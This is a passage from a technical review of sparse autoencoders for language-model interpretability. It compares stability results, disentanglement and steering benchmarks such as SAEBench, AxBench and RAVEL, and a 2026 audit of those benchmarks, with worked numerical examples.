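The plain iSAE uses the first two changes, and iSAE-ME adds the five-step encoder. Their guarantee requires varied feature strengths and good reconstruction, in addition to the earlier conditions on directions and co-occurrence. The disagreement between two runs in directions and feature values approaches zero as the reconstruction error does.

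The table compares pairs of runs. Direction similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched directions. Activity overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic: direction similarity | Synthetic: activity overlap | Pythia-160M: direction similarity | Pythia-160M: activity overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
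| Top-K with signed features | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, but the comparison puts ordinary Top-K SAEs at a disadvantage. The true features were negative as often as positive, so a Top-K SAE would need two features for each true feature, but it had only one. The synthetic values were also independent before all but the k largest were set to zero, so the test did not include the strong correlations that cause problems elsewhere.

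On Pythia-160M, signed features alone gave the most stable result. iSAE-ME was slightly less stable than ordinary Top-K, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. In the vision model DINOv2, the plain iSAE had the highest activity overlap, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for Top-K. Their changes help in some real models, but the near-perfect stability has so far appeared only on synthetic data.

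### Stable but wrong features

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two runs that find different features cannot both be right, though two runs that agree can both be wrong. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions u and v, each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and a ReLU SAE has three features and no constant term in the decoder. The values of the active features add up to at least the length of the reconstructed activation, with equality only if all the active features point the same way as the activation. The lowest penalty therefore requires one feature for u alone, one for v alone and one for u + v, even though there are only two concepts. An encoder can produce these features exactly, for example with the direction (1, −1) for the u feature.

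No other set of three directions does as well, so every run that reaches the optimum finds the same features. But the u feature is inactive whenever v is present, so it can't detect every case of u. This happens even if u and v are independent.

Trained ReLU SAEs were the most stable type in both seed studies, but they did badly on all three main scores in *SynthSAEBench*. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, they recovered none of the true features at the 0.95 threshold.

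### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, propose a method with a guarantee about the true concepts, not just about agreement between runs. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, without labels for which ones. Its input is the difference between the two activations, δ = x′ − x. It minimises

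average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

subject to a limit β on the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ). The encoder r and decoder q are both linear apart from a constant, so a feature can be negative when a concept becomes weaker.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts. Concepts that stay the same within a pair then cancel in the difference.
- The directions of the concepts that do change are linearly independent. There can be no more of these concepts than dimensions, although the model may encode many others.
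- The changes are varied enough to span every direction in the space of changing concepts.
- For any two changing concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

In the proof, the first three assumptions imply that an SSAE with one feature per changing concept can reconstruct the differences perfectly, and that any such solution must be an invertible linear mix of the true changes. The limit β then rules out mixes that combine concepts. Suppose tense changes by t and sentiment by s, and the features are t + s and t − s. If only tense changes, both features are non-zero. If both concepts change by amounts that vary continuously, the amounts almost never cancel, so both features are again non-zero. The mix therefore has more non-zero features than there are changed concepts when one concept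 changes, and the same number when both do. If β equals the average number of concepts that really change, only the true concepts, up to order and scale, satisfy the limit.

This argument still holds when concepts are correlated, as long as each sometimes changes without the other. If tense and sentiment change together in 99% of pairs, the mixed features still have more non-zero entries across the remaining 1%, and they don't have fewer in any pair. A VAE with a factorized prior, in contrast, fits correlated data worse when it keeps the concepts separate. But if sentiment changed only when tense did, the features t + s and s would have no more non-zero entries than t and s, and the limit could not rule them out.

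In practice, the guarantee is weaker. The number of non-zero entries is hard to limit directly during training, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of their absolute values instead, as in an ordinary sparsity penalty. This brings back the earlier threshold, beyond which representing two perpendicular concepts of equal strength as a mix gives a smaller sum. Many concepts in language are also closer to yes-or-no properties than to continuous quantities. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts with correlation ρ, randomly drawn pairs differ in both concepts with probability (1 + ρ²)/4 and in exactly one with probability (1 − ρ²)/2. The mix has the smaller sum once ρ exceeds about 0.41.

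The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts can form a pair, but two unrelated texts may differ in most of the concepts found in either one. The difference between their activations is then often less sparse than the activations themselves, and more concepts may change than there are dimensions. Pairs of closely related texts avoid both problems, but someone has to find or write them. The SSAE reached an MCC of 0.90 in the paper's test with two correlated concepts, where each pair changed only one of them.

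## Single-concept and side-effect tests on real language models

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, and two training runs can agree on features that match no concept. Researchers therefore test features indirectly, by measuring how well a feature detects a labelled concept or by changing the feature and observing what the model does. Most of these tests cover one concept at a time. A few also look for side effects on other concepts, but a 2026 audit found two of these side-effect tests unreliable.

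### Detecting and describing one concept

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes two common single-concept tests. One of these, sparse probing, works like Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes but uses only the k features whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, where k is small. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single feature is enough to detect the concept. A Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features has an average accuracy of 0.72 at k = 1 and 0.85 at k = 5. Probing the raw coordinates of the activation gives about 0.65.

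The other test needs no labels. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. A mixed feature can score well, because a description such as "legal or medical terms" may predict its activations perfectly.

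Sparse probing can miss mixing too. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. A feature that tracks only gender detects gender with 100% accuracy and profession with 90%. If no other feature does better on profession, both concepts get high scores from the same feature, and a reader can't tell this from the scores alone.

Both tests also ignore the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each feature had another feature's direction. Sparse probing accuracy fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the description score stayed at 0.790, even though steering with the shuffled features would have changed the wrong concepts.

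### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods on steering as well as detection. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. They trained the methods that need labels on 144 texts per concept, of which 72 contained the concept and were written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 did not contain it. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

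In the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured its score on the other half.

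| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means asking a language model to rate how strongly the concept is present, or instructing the model to include it. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

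Inaccurate feature descriptions caused most of the SAEs' gap in detection, since choosing the feature with labelled texts instead of by its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task was fairly easy, as a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.914. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAE features. This fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that logistic regression can find a direction that is good for detecting a concept but poor for controlling it.

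Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it used poorly chosen features. They matched features of Gemma Scope SAEs with the tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. The selected features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but because the selection kept only the most promising pairs, it doesn't show that a concept chosen in advance will have one.

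Neither study measures side effects on other concepts. AxBench's ratings for fluency and instruction-following penalise steering that makes the text incoherent or irrelevant. But if a past-tense direction also made every answer more cheerful, the answers could still get full marks on all three ratings.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing the others. Its data covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone.

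The test uses an interchange intervention, which gives a feature the value it would have had on a different input. "Feature" here can also mean a group of SAE features or a subspace with several dimensions. To test a supposed country feature, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

- Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
- Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and set the feature to the recorded value at the last token of "Paris". The answer should change from France to Japan.
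- Make the same edit in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to the other city's country. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct for the original city, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is the mean of the two. An edit that does nothing has a cause score near zero and an isolation score near 100%, so the baseline for the combined score is about 50%.

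Huang and colleagues applied this test to Llama 2 7B. The table gives the results for the country feature on cities not in the training data.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Linear adversarial probe | 56% | 38% | 47% |
| DAS | 84% | 30% | 57% |
| Multi-task DAS | 66% | 83% | 74% |

The linear adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal makes the country hard to predict. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace on interchange interventions until the swap produces the desired answer. Ordinary DAS trains the subspace only to change the country, and it scored highest on cause and lowest on isolation. The multi-task version also trains the subspace to keep the other answers the same, which raised isolation from 30% to 83% and lowered cause from 84% to 66%. A method that optimises for one concept alone can therefore find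 a direction with many side effects, even if a more selective one exists.

Across all five types of entity, the SAE's combined score on unseen entities was 48.6%, compared with 60.1% for multi-task DAS. The SAE was no better than an edit that does nothing. But the comparison favours DAS, which was trained on the same kind of intervention that the test uses. The SAE was trained on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity, and Huang and colleagues selected its features with a linear classifier instead of by their effect on the model. Its reconstruction error could also change the model's answers.

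Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of the five supervised methods, although they could separate language from continent. This may be because of how the model computes these attributes. If it infers a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language, and no featurizer can prevent this without also interfering with that inference. The isolation score can be high despite such a failure because it averages over the other attributes. If an edit to the country always changed the language but left the other four attributes unchanged, isolation would still be 80%.

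In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the test to four public SAEs. They tried to change the country GPT-2 Small associates with a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select which features to swap. They did the same for neurons as a baseline, and used DAS to find out how much separation was possible.

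When the researchers changed the country at layer 1, DAS had a combined score of 94% and neurons had 71%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, had 73%, and the other three had between 43% and 59%. The OpenAI SAE's features changed the country in 95% of cases but kept the continent in only 51%. The model's representations don't explain this failure, because the DAS result shows that separate subspaces for country and continent exist. The DAS score may be somewhat too high, however, because only 40 cities met the researchers' requirements and the same cities appeared in training and testing, although in different pairs.

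Poor reconstruction also explains part of the SAEs' failure. At layer 1, replacing the activation with one SAE's reconstruction, without any edit, left GPT-2 with only 56% of its knowledge about these cities. That SAE had the lowest combined score, 43%. Adding back the reconstruction error, as in Mueller and colleagues' steering procedure, would avoid this damage, and the score would then better reflect how far the features mix country with continent.

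### Two tests that delete features

*SAEBench* includes a version of RAVEL, and Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that try to delete a concept by setting features to zero. The tests are meant to show whether a small group of features contains the whole concept and whether it contains anything else. Deleting a concept requires finding all the features that carry it, whereas steering can succeed with only a few.

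Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to distinguish surgeons from nurses, but uses only biographies of male surgeons and female nurses. The probe can then rely on profession, gender or both. On balanced biographies its accuracy is, say, 65%, while a probe trained on balanced data reaches 95%. The experimenter zeroes the N features whose average activations differ most between men and women, then tests the biased probe again without retraining it. If its accuracy rises to 77%, the edit has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap, and the SCR score is 0.4. The score is low if the N features miss much of the information about gender or also contain information about profession that the probe uses.

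Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) compares classes of the same kind, such as four professions. The experimenter trains one probe for each profession, finds the N features that matter most to the nurse probe, and sets them to zero. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for the nurse probe and by an average of 4 points for the other three, the score for nurses is 0.16. The overall score is the average across the professions.

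Both tests take little compute because they don't run the rest of the language model. For the same reason, they measure separation only in the SAE's version of the activation, so a high score doesn't guarantee a selective effect on the model's text.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. As SAEs grew wider, SCR scores fell for most other types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. These results added to the evidence from lower absorption rates and were important support for the view that the nested design separates concepts better, provided the two tests measure what their designers intended.

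### The 2026 audit

Chanin, who had helped build *SAEBench*, examined its tests in three ways in the audit of May 2026. The first was to run each test five times, with different random seeds, on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation came from the test. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

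| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The larger sparse-probing suite, which uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, is much more precise than the original five-dataset suite.

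RAVEL's combined score is more stable than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those two scores each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02, while their mean varied by only 0.001, so when one rose, the other must have fallen by nearly the same amount. This is probably because some runs swapped more features than others, which changes the target more often but also causes more side effects. The combined score is therefore reliable for ranking SAEs, but a user who mainly wants to avoid side effects needs the isolation score, which is much noisier.

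The second check followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. The sparse-probing scores, the description score and RAVEL's combined score all rose. SCR at N = 10, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats as the standard setting, fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose at N = 10 but fell in all four SAEs at N = 50 or more. At N = 20, the setting for which Karvonen and colleagues had mainly reported results, SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs and TPP gave mixed results.

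Chanin considers a decline during training a clear sign of a bad test. That conclusion is a little hasty, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve at both while becoming more entangled. Sparsity has this effect in absorption, for example. The decline is a reason to suspect the tests, but confirming that they are at fault requires SAEs whose quality is known independently.

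For the third check, Chanin trained 35 such SAEs on the synthetic activations of *SynthSAEBench* and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP that used true features as the concepts. If a test works, its ranking of the SAEs should resemble their ranking by decoder-match MCC or by F1. For sparse probing on single true features, the rank correlation with MCC was 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.49 at k = 16. For TPP at N = 10, the rank correlation was −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1.

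SCR did better at N = 10, where its correlation with MCC was 0.65, but the correlation fell to −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, an artificial SAE made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and a test of separation should not score a flawed SAE above a perfect one. On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each value is based on only five trained SAEs.

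The audit therefore gives good reasons not to use SCR and TPP to rank SAEs. Both scores do depend on the features' directions, since shuffling the decoder reduced them to about zero. But this only shows that they can detect a completely broken SAE, and researchers need to compare SAEs that all work reasonably well.

The larger sparse-probing suite performed best of these tests, and it also best distinguished the four SAEs during training. But it has the same weakness as any single-concept test. With synthetic activations and k = 16, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single true features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. MCC is not very sensitive to hedging, so a test can agree well with MCC and still miss hedged features.

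RAVEL is the only side-effect test that did well in the audit. Shuffling the decoder lowered its combined score from 0.70 to 0.29. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds, this score was one of only seven out of 34 that clearly distinguished the SAEs. The other six were four measures of basic SAE performance and two scores from the larger sparse-probing suite. However, the three seeds agreed only weakly on the ranking (average rank correlation 0.20). Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because it needs a language model that answers questions about cities, and synthetic activations don't come from one. So there is evidence that RAVEL's combined score is repeatable and responds to severe damage, but not that it ranks SAEs by how well they recover the true features.

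### Separating one class of text from another

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025; published at EACL 2026) compared SAE features with the neurons of the underlying models, Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. It used five datasets that divide texts or words into classes, such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech, and selected the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation for each class. For parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38% of the top neurons, compared with about 18% of the top features in an SAE with 16,000 features.

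A feature can respond to several classes but have clearly different values for each. To take this into account, Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much a feature's distribution of values differs between k classes:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the feature's values over all classes together minus the average entropy within each class. Separability is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if a feature is either on or off, and is on for 90% of texts in one class and 10% in the other, JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and separability is 0.73. On news topics, average separability for Gemma was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for the SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 for the one with 65,000.

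These figures are weaker evidence for disentanglement than they appear. If a feature always had the value 1 for world news, 2 for sport, 3 for business and 4 for technology, its separability would be 1, even though it responds to all four topics. The researchers also assign a separability of 1 to any feature whose activations all belong to one class. This includes any feature that is active only once in the dataset, so rare features may account for some of the SAEs' advantage. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes the need for concept labels as the score's main limitation and proposes a score that works without them.

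Fereidouni and colleagues also tested for side effects by trying to remove one class from the model's activations. Their score was the fall in accuracy for that class minus the average fall for the other classes. Their own method reduces a feature's value in proportion to the estimated probability that the value comes from the target class. On news topics, this method scored 0.35 with Gemma's neurons and 0.60 with the larger SAE. Across all datasets and SAEs, SAE features did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons.

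Setting the most active features to zero, as SCR and TPP do with the features they select, worked much less well. SAE features beat neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, the edit harmed the other classes as much as its target in all four Gemma SAEs, giving a difference of zero. The editing method can therefore matter as much as the choice of featurizer.

This experiment supports the claim that SAE features separate classes better than neurons do. But the classes in each dataset are mutually exclusive, since a news article in the data has only one topic and a word has only one part of speech. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test whether removing one concept leaves another intact when the two can occur in any combination, as tense and sentiment can.

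## Four labelled concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences that freely combine tense, sentiment, voice and topic, with correct labels for all four concepts. This let them steer one concept and measure the effect on the other three. They also correlated two of the concepts in the featurizers' training data to find out when correlation starts to do harm.

### The grammar and its eleven values

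The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace abstract symbols step by step until only words are left. For example, a start symbol marked "active, present" can become a subject, a verb and an object. A subject marked "news, positive" can become "the successful team", and one marked "fantasy, negative" can become "the evil sorcerer". Because these marks determine the words, the labels of the finished sentence are known exactly.

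The four concepts are voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Together they have eleven values, and most of the tests treat each value as a separate yes-or-no label.

| Sentence | Voice | Tense | Domain | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings. | Active | Present | Science | Positive |
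| Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land. | Active | Past | Fantasy | Negative |
| The event was explained in the recent report. | Passive | Past | News | Neutral |

The dataset has 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues had already used a grammar of English to study SAEs in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, but their models were trained only on such artificial text. Mueller and colleagues used ordinary pretrained language models.

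In the basic dataset, the values of each concept are about equally common and no two concepts are correlated. To correlate science with positive sentiment, the researchers sampled sentences with both values more often. If all combinations start out equally common, one sentence in twelve is both scientific and positive. To reach ρ = 0.5 only by repeating these sentences, they would have to become about nine times as common relative to the rest, making up 46% of the data. Repetition alone cannot raise ρ above 0.71. For a higher ρ, the training set must also leave out many sentences that have only one of the two values. The training data for a featurizer at ρ = 0.9 therefore differs from the data at ρ = 0 in how common science and positive sentiment each are, as well as in how often they occur together.

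### Models and featurizers

The researchers trained ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs with k = 128, and SpaDE, the distance-based type that handles irregular clusters, on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between paired texts, on the final layer. Logistic regression probes, one for each of the eleven values, were the supervised comparison. The researchers also used three baselines: an SAE with random weights, the raw coordinates of the activation, and public SAEs trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

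The ReLU SAEs were unusually dense, which affects how far their results apply elsewhere. On a typical input, 41–46% of their features were active in Pythia and about half in Gemma, compared with less than 3% for the Top-K SAEs and less than 0.5% for the public ones.

For the SSAEs, the researchers paired each sentence with another drawn at random. When all values are equally common, two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and in exactly one concept only 15% of the time. The method works best with more closely related pairs than these.

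### Recovering the concepts as correlation rises

To compute MCC, Mueller and colleagues found the feature most correlated with each value in the training data, then measured that feature's correlation with the value on the test sentences. For a probe, the feature is its score. They averaged the correlations over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. This procedure avoids two of MCC's faults described earlier, because the test sentences are balanced and aren't used to choose the features. But it allows two values to share a feature, so a feature that mixes science with positive sentiment can count as the best match for both.

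Probes had by far the highest MCC until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to ρ = 0.5 and then declined. When the researchers correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, the probes' scores again dropped sharply once ρ reached 0.9. The earlier calculation for least-squares probes predicts this pattern when there is little noise. These activations had little noise, since the probes trained on balanced data classified almost perfectly.

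SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best among the unsupervised methods, although Top-K SAEs were weaker on positive sentiment. SpaDE, like the probes, was stable up to 0.5 and got worse above that. The public SAEs were about as good as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and much better at recovering the past tense. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone with a large enough general dataset may not need to collect data about particular concepts.

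The MCC of the SSAEs stayed level all the way to ρ = 1, which the paper attributes to their theoretical guarantee. This explanation is doubtful, because the guarantee requires that each concept sometimes changes without the other, and at ρ = 1 science and positive sentiment always change together. If the matching data has the same perfect correlation, the two labels are identical there, so the same feature must be matched to both. On the balanced test sentences the labels are uncorrelated, so the squares of that feature's correlations with them add up to at most 1, and the average of the two correlations can then be no higher than 0.71.

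MCC could still stay level, because it is an average in which science and positive together have a weight of only 15%. Science is one of four domain values, and positive is one of three sentiment values. If both correlations fell from 0.6 to 0.3, MCC would drop by about 0.04. The same averaging hid entanglement in Träuble and colleagues' image models.

Even when the concepts were uncorrelated, the MCCs of the SAEs were far from 1, but not all of the shortfall reflects a failure of the featurizers. Suppose a single feature is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive sentences. It records sentiment perfectly, but its correlation with the yes-or-no label is only 0.87 for positive, −0.87 for negative and 0 for neutral. The average absolute correlation is 0.58.

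### One concept per feature, many features per concept

Every type of SAE scored high on the DCI measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, unlike the raw activations, but completeness was low. This means that a simple probe can recover all four concepts from the SAE features, and most features help to predict only one concept, but each concept is spread over many features.

Having far more features than concepts, as is the case here, can inflate disentanglement scores. That is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the raw activations also have hundreds or thousands of coordinates for four concepts and scored lower.

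To find out how many features a concept needs, the researchers trained sparse probes limited to k features. For Top-K SAEs, SpaDE, SSAEs and the public SAEs, the probes' performance began to level off at about ten features, where they recovered most of the performance of an ordinary probe on the whole activation. For the ReLU SAEs, performance hadn't levelled off even between ten and 50 features, which is less surprising because so many of their features were active at once.

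Positive sentiment may take ten features because these sentences express it through many different words, such as "brilliant", "remarkable" and "talented". An SAE with a separate feature for each group of words would produce this combination of high disentanglement and low completeness. Mueller and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the concepts themselves have more than one dimension, as the days of the week do.

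Because disentanglement was high, the researchers expected that steering a concept's best feature would change that concept and little else. The low completeness was already some reason for caution, because it meant that a single feature controlled only part of a concept.

### Steering one value and reading all eleven

In the steering test, the researchers applied the procedure introduced earlier to one feature at a time, usually with α = 5:

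h̃ = decode(f with fᵢ = α · max fᵢ) + (h − decode(f))

Here h is the original activation and f is its features. The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, so h̃ differs from h only because of the edited feature. The researchers then ran the rest of the model and applied one probe per concept to the final layer. They trained these probes on uncorrelated sentences, and each probe assigns a probability to every value of its concept.

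For each value, they steered the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it. That may be the wrong choice, since *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features which respond to a concept are often poor at producing it. So they repeated the test with features chosen by gradient attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the final-layer probe's score to estimate how much the score would change if the feature were zero. The effects were much larger and selectivity was slightly lower, but the overall pattern was the same.

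Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log probability of value j when value i's feature is steered. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the effects of other features on that value. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. The table gives the mean of each score, with the highest individual score in brackets.

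| SAE and model | Selectivity, ρ = 0.1 | Selectivity, ρ = 0.9 | Independence, ρ = 0.1 | Independence, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Pythia | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| ReLU, Gemma | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K, Pythia | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Top-K, Gemma | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
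| SSAE, Pythia | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| SSAE, Gemma | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Neither score has a maximum of 1. A sentiment feature has eight off-target values: two for voice, two for tense and four for domain. A selectivity of 0.25 means that its side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so the average side effect is half as large as the intended one. If steering changed all eight values as much as the target, selectivity would be 0.125, so a typical feature is only two or three times better than one with no selectivity. The best feature of the Top-K SAE on Gemma, with a score of 1.21, is much more selective. With eight off-target values, its average side effect would be about a tenth of the intended effect.

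The scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A shift in tense counts twice, because past becomes more likely and present becomes less likely, so the eight off-target values represent only three other concepts.

Log probabilities also treat increases and decreases unequally. Suppose steering raises the probability of positive sentiment from 1/3 to 0.99, and also moves past and present from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The intended change in log probability is 1.09 and the two side effects add up to 2.20, for a selectivity of 0.50. In log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the same steering produces an intended change of 5.29 and side effects that add up to 4.39, for a selectivity of 1.20. If the researchers computed the scores from log probabilities, as the formulas are written, the intended increase has an upper limit, while side effects that lower a probability have none.

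Even if these objections to the size of the ratio are right, the side effects remain. The paper's heatmaps, which use log odds, also show clear effects on unrelated concepts for every type of SAE.

### Why did correlation make so little difference?

Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make steering less selective. Of the twelve mean scores in the table, seven rose, three fell and two stayed the same. The largest change was an improvement, from 0.33 to 0.62 for the SSAE on Pythia, but much of it came from one feature that scored 2.74. If the mean covers all eleven values, the other ten features averaged about 0.41, up from 0.28.

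Most of the side effects may come from something other than correlation in the SAE's training data, such as the model itself or the practice of steering one feature out of ten, since they were already present at ρ = 0.1. But the mean scores are also badly suited to detecting damage to one pair of values. The correlation should mainly make the science feature affect positive sentiment and the positive feature affect science, which are only two of the roughly ninety effects averaged in the table.

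A few generated texts suggest that strong correlation has a specific effect. Mueller and colleagues steered Pythia towards positive sentiment after the words "It has been found that". With an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, the model wrote about "the most important part of the process", and with one trained at ρ = 1, it wrote about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system. Steering Gemma towards science turned a fairy-tale opening into the story of a girl with a rare genetic disorder, and at ρ = 1 the girl was also "brave". These are only examples, and they come from the extreme case in which nothing in the training data separates the two values. The individual effects of science on positive sentiment, and the reverse, at several values of ρ would be much better evidence than these examples or the averages.

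Top-K SAEs recovered the concepts better than most other types, but at ρ = 0.1 they steered no more selectively than ReLU SAEs. High disentanglement scores went together with low selectivity throughout. So a researcher who picked an SAE by a standard score, MCC or D, would have learned little about the side effects of steering with it.

### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They call two features disjoint if steering both has the same effect as adding their separate effects:

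Δ(both) = Δ(first) + Δ(second)

For pairs of one relevant and one unrelated feature, they compared the predicted sum with the actual change in log odds. The R² between them was 1.00 in 19 of 24 cases, and the lowest was 0.93, for a ReLU SAE on Gemma. Raising the correlation to 0.9 made no difference here either.

Near-perfect disjointness is compatible with poor selectivity. The numbers in the following example are changes in log odds.

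| Features steered | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +4 | +2 |
| Positive sentiment | +2 | +4 |
| Both | +6 | +6 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features are disjoint, but each has a side effect half as large as its intended effect. Features can also be perfectly selective without being disjoint. This would happen if the science feature raised only science, by 4, and the sentiment feature raised only sentiment, by 4, but steering both at once raised each concept by only 2.

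Additive side effects are easier to manage because a user can predict and perhaps cancel them. If effects are also proportional to steering strength, applying the science feature at strength 2 and the sentiment feature at strength −1 gives 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 for science and 2 × 2 − 4 = 0 for sentiment. This is the same kind of correction as the direction (1, −0.5) in the earlier example of tense and sentiment scores. The correction requires knowing all the relevant side effects, which is feasible for four concepts but much harder for thousands.

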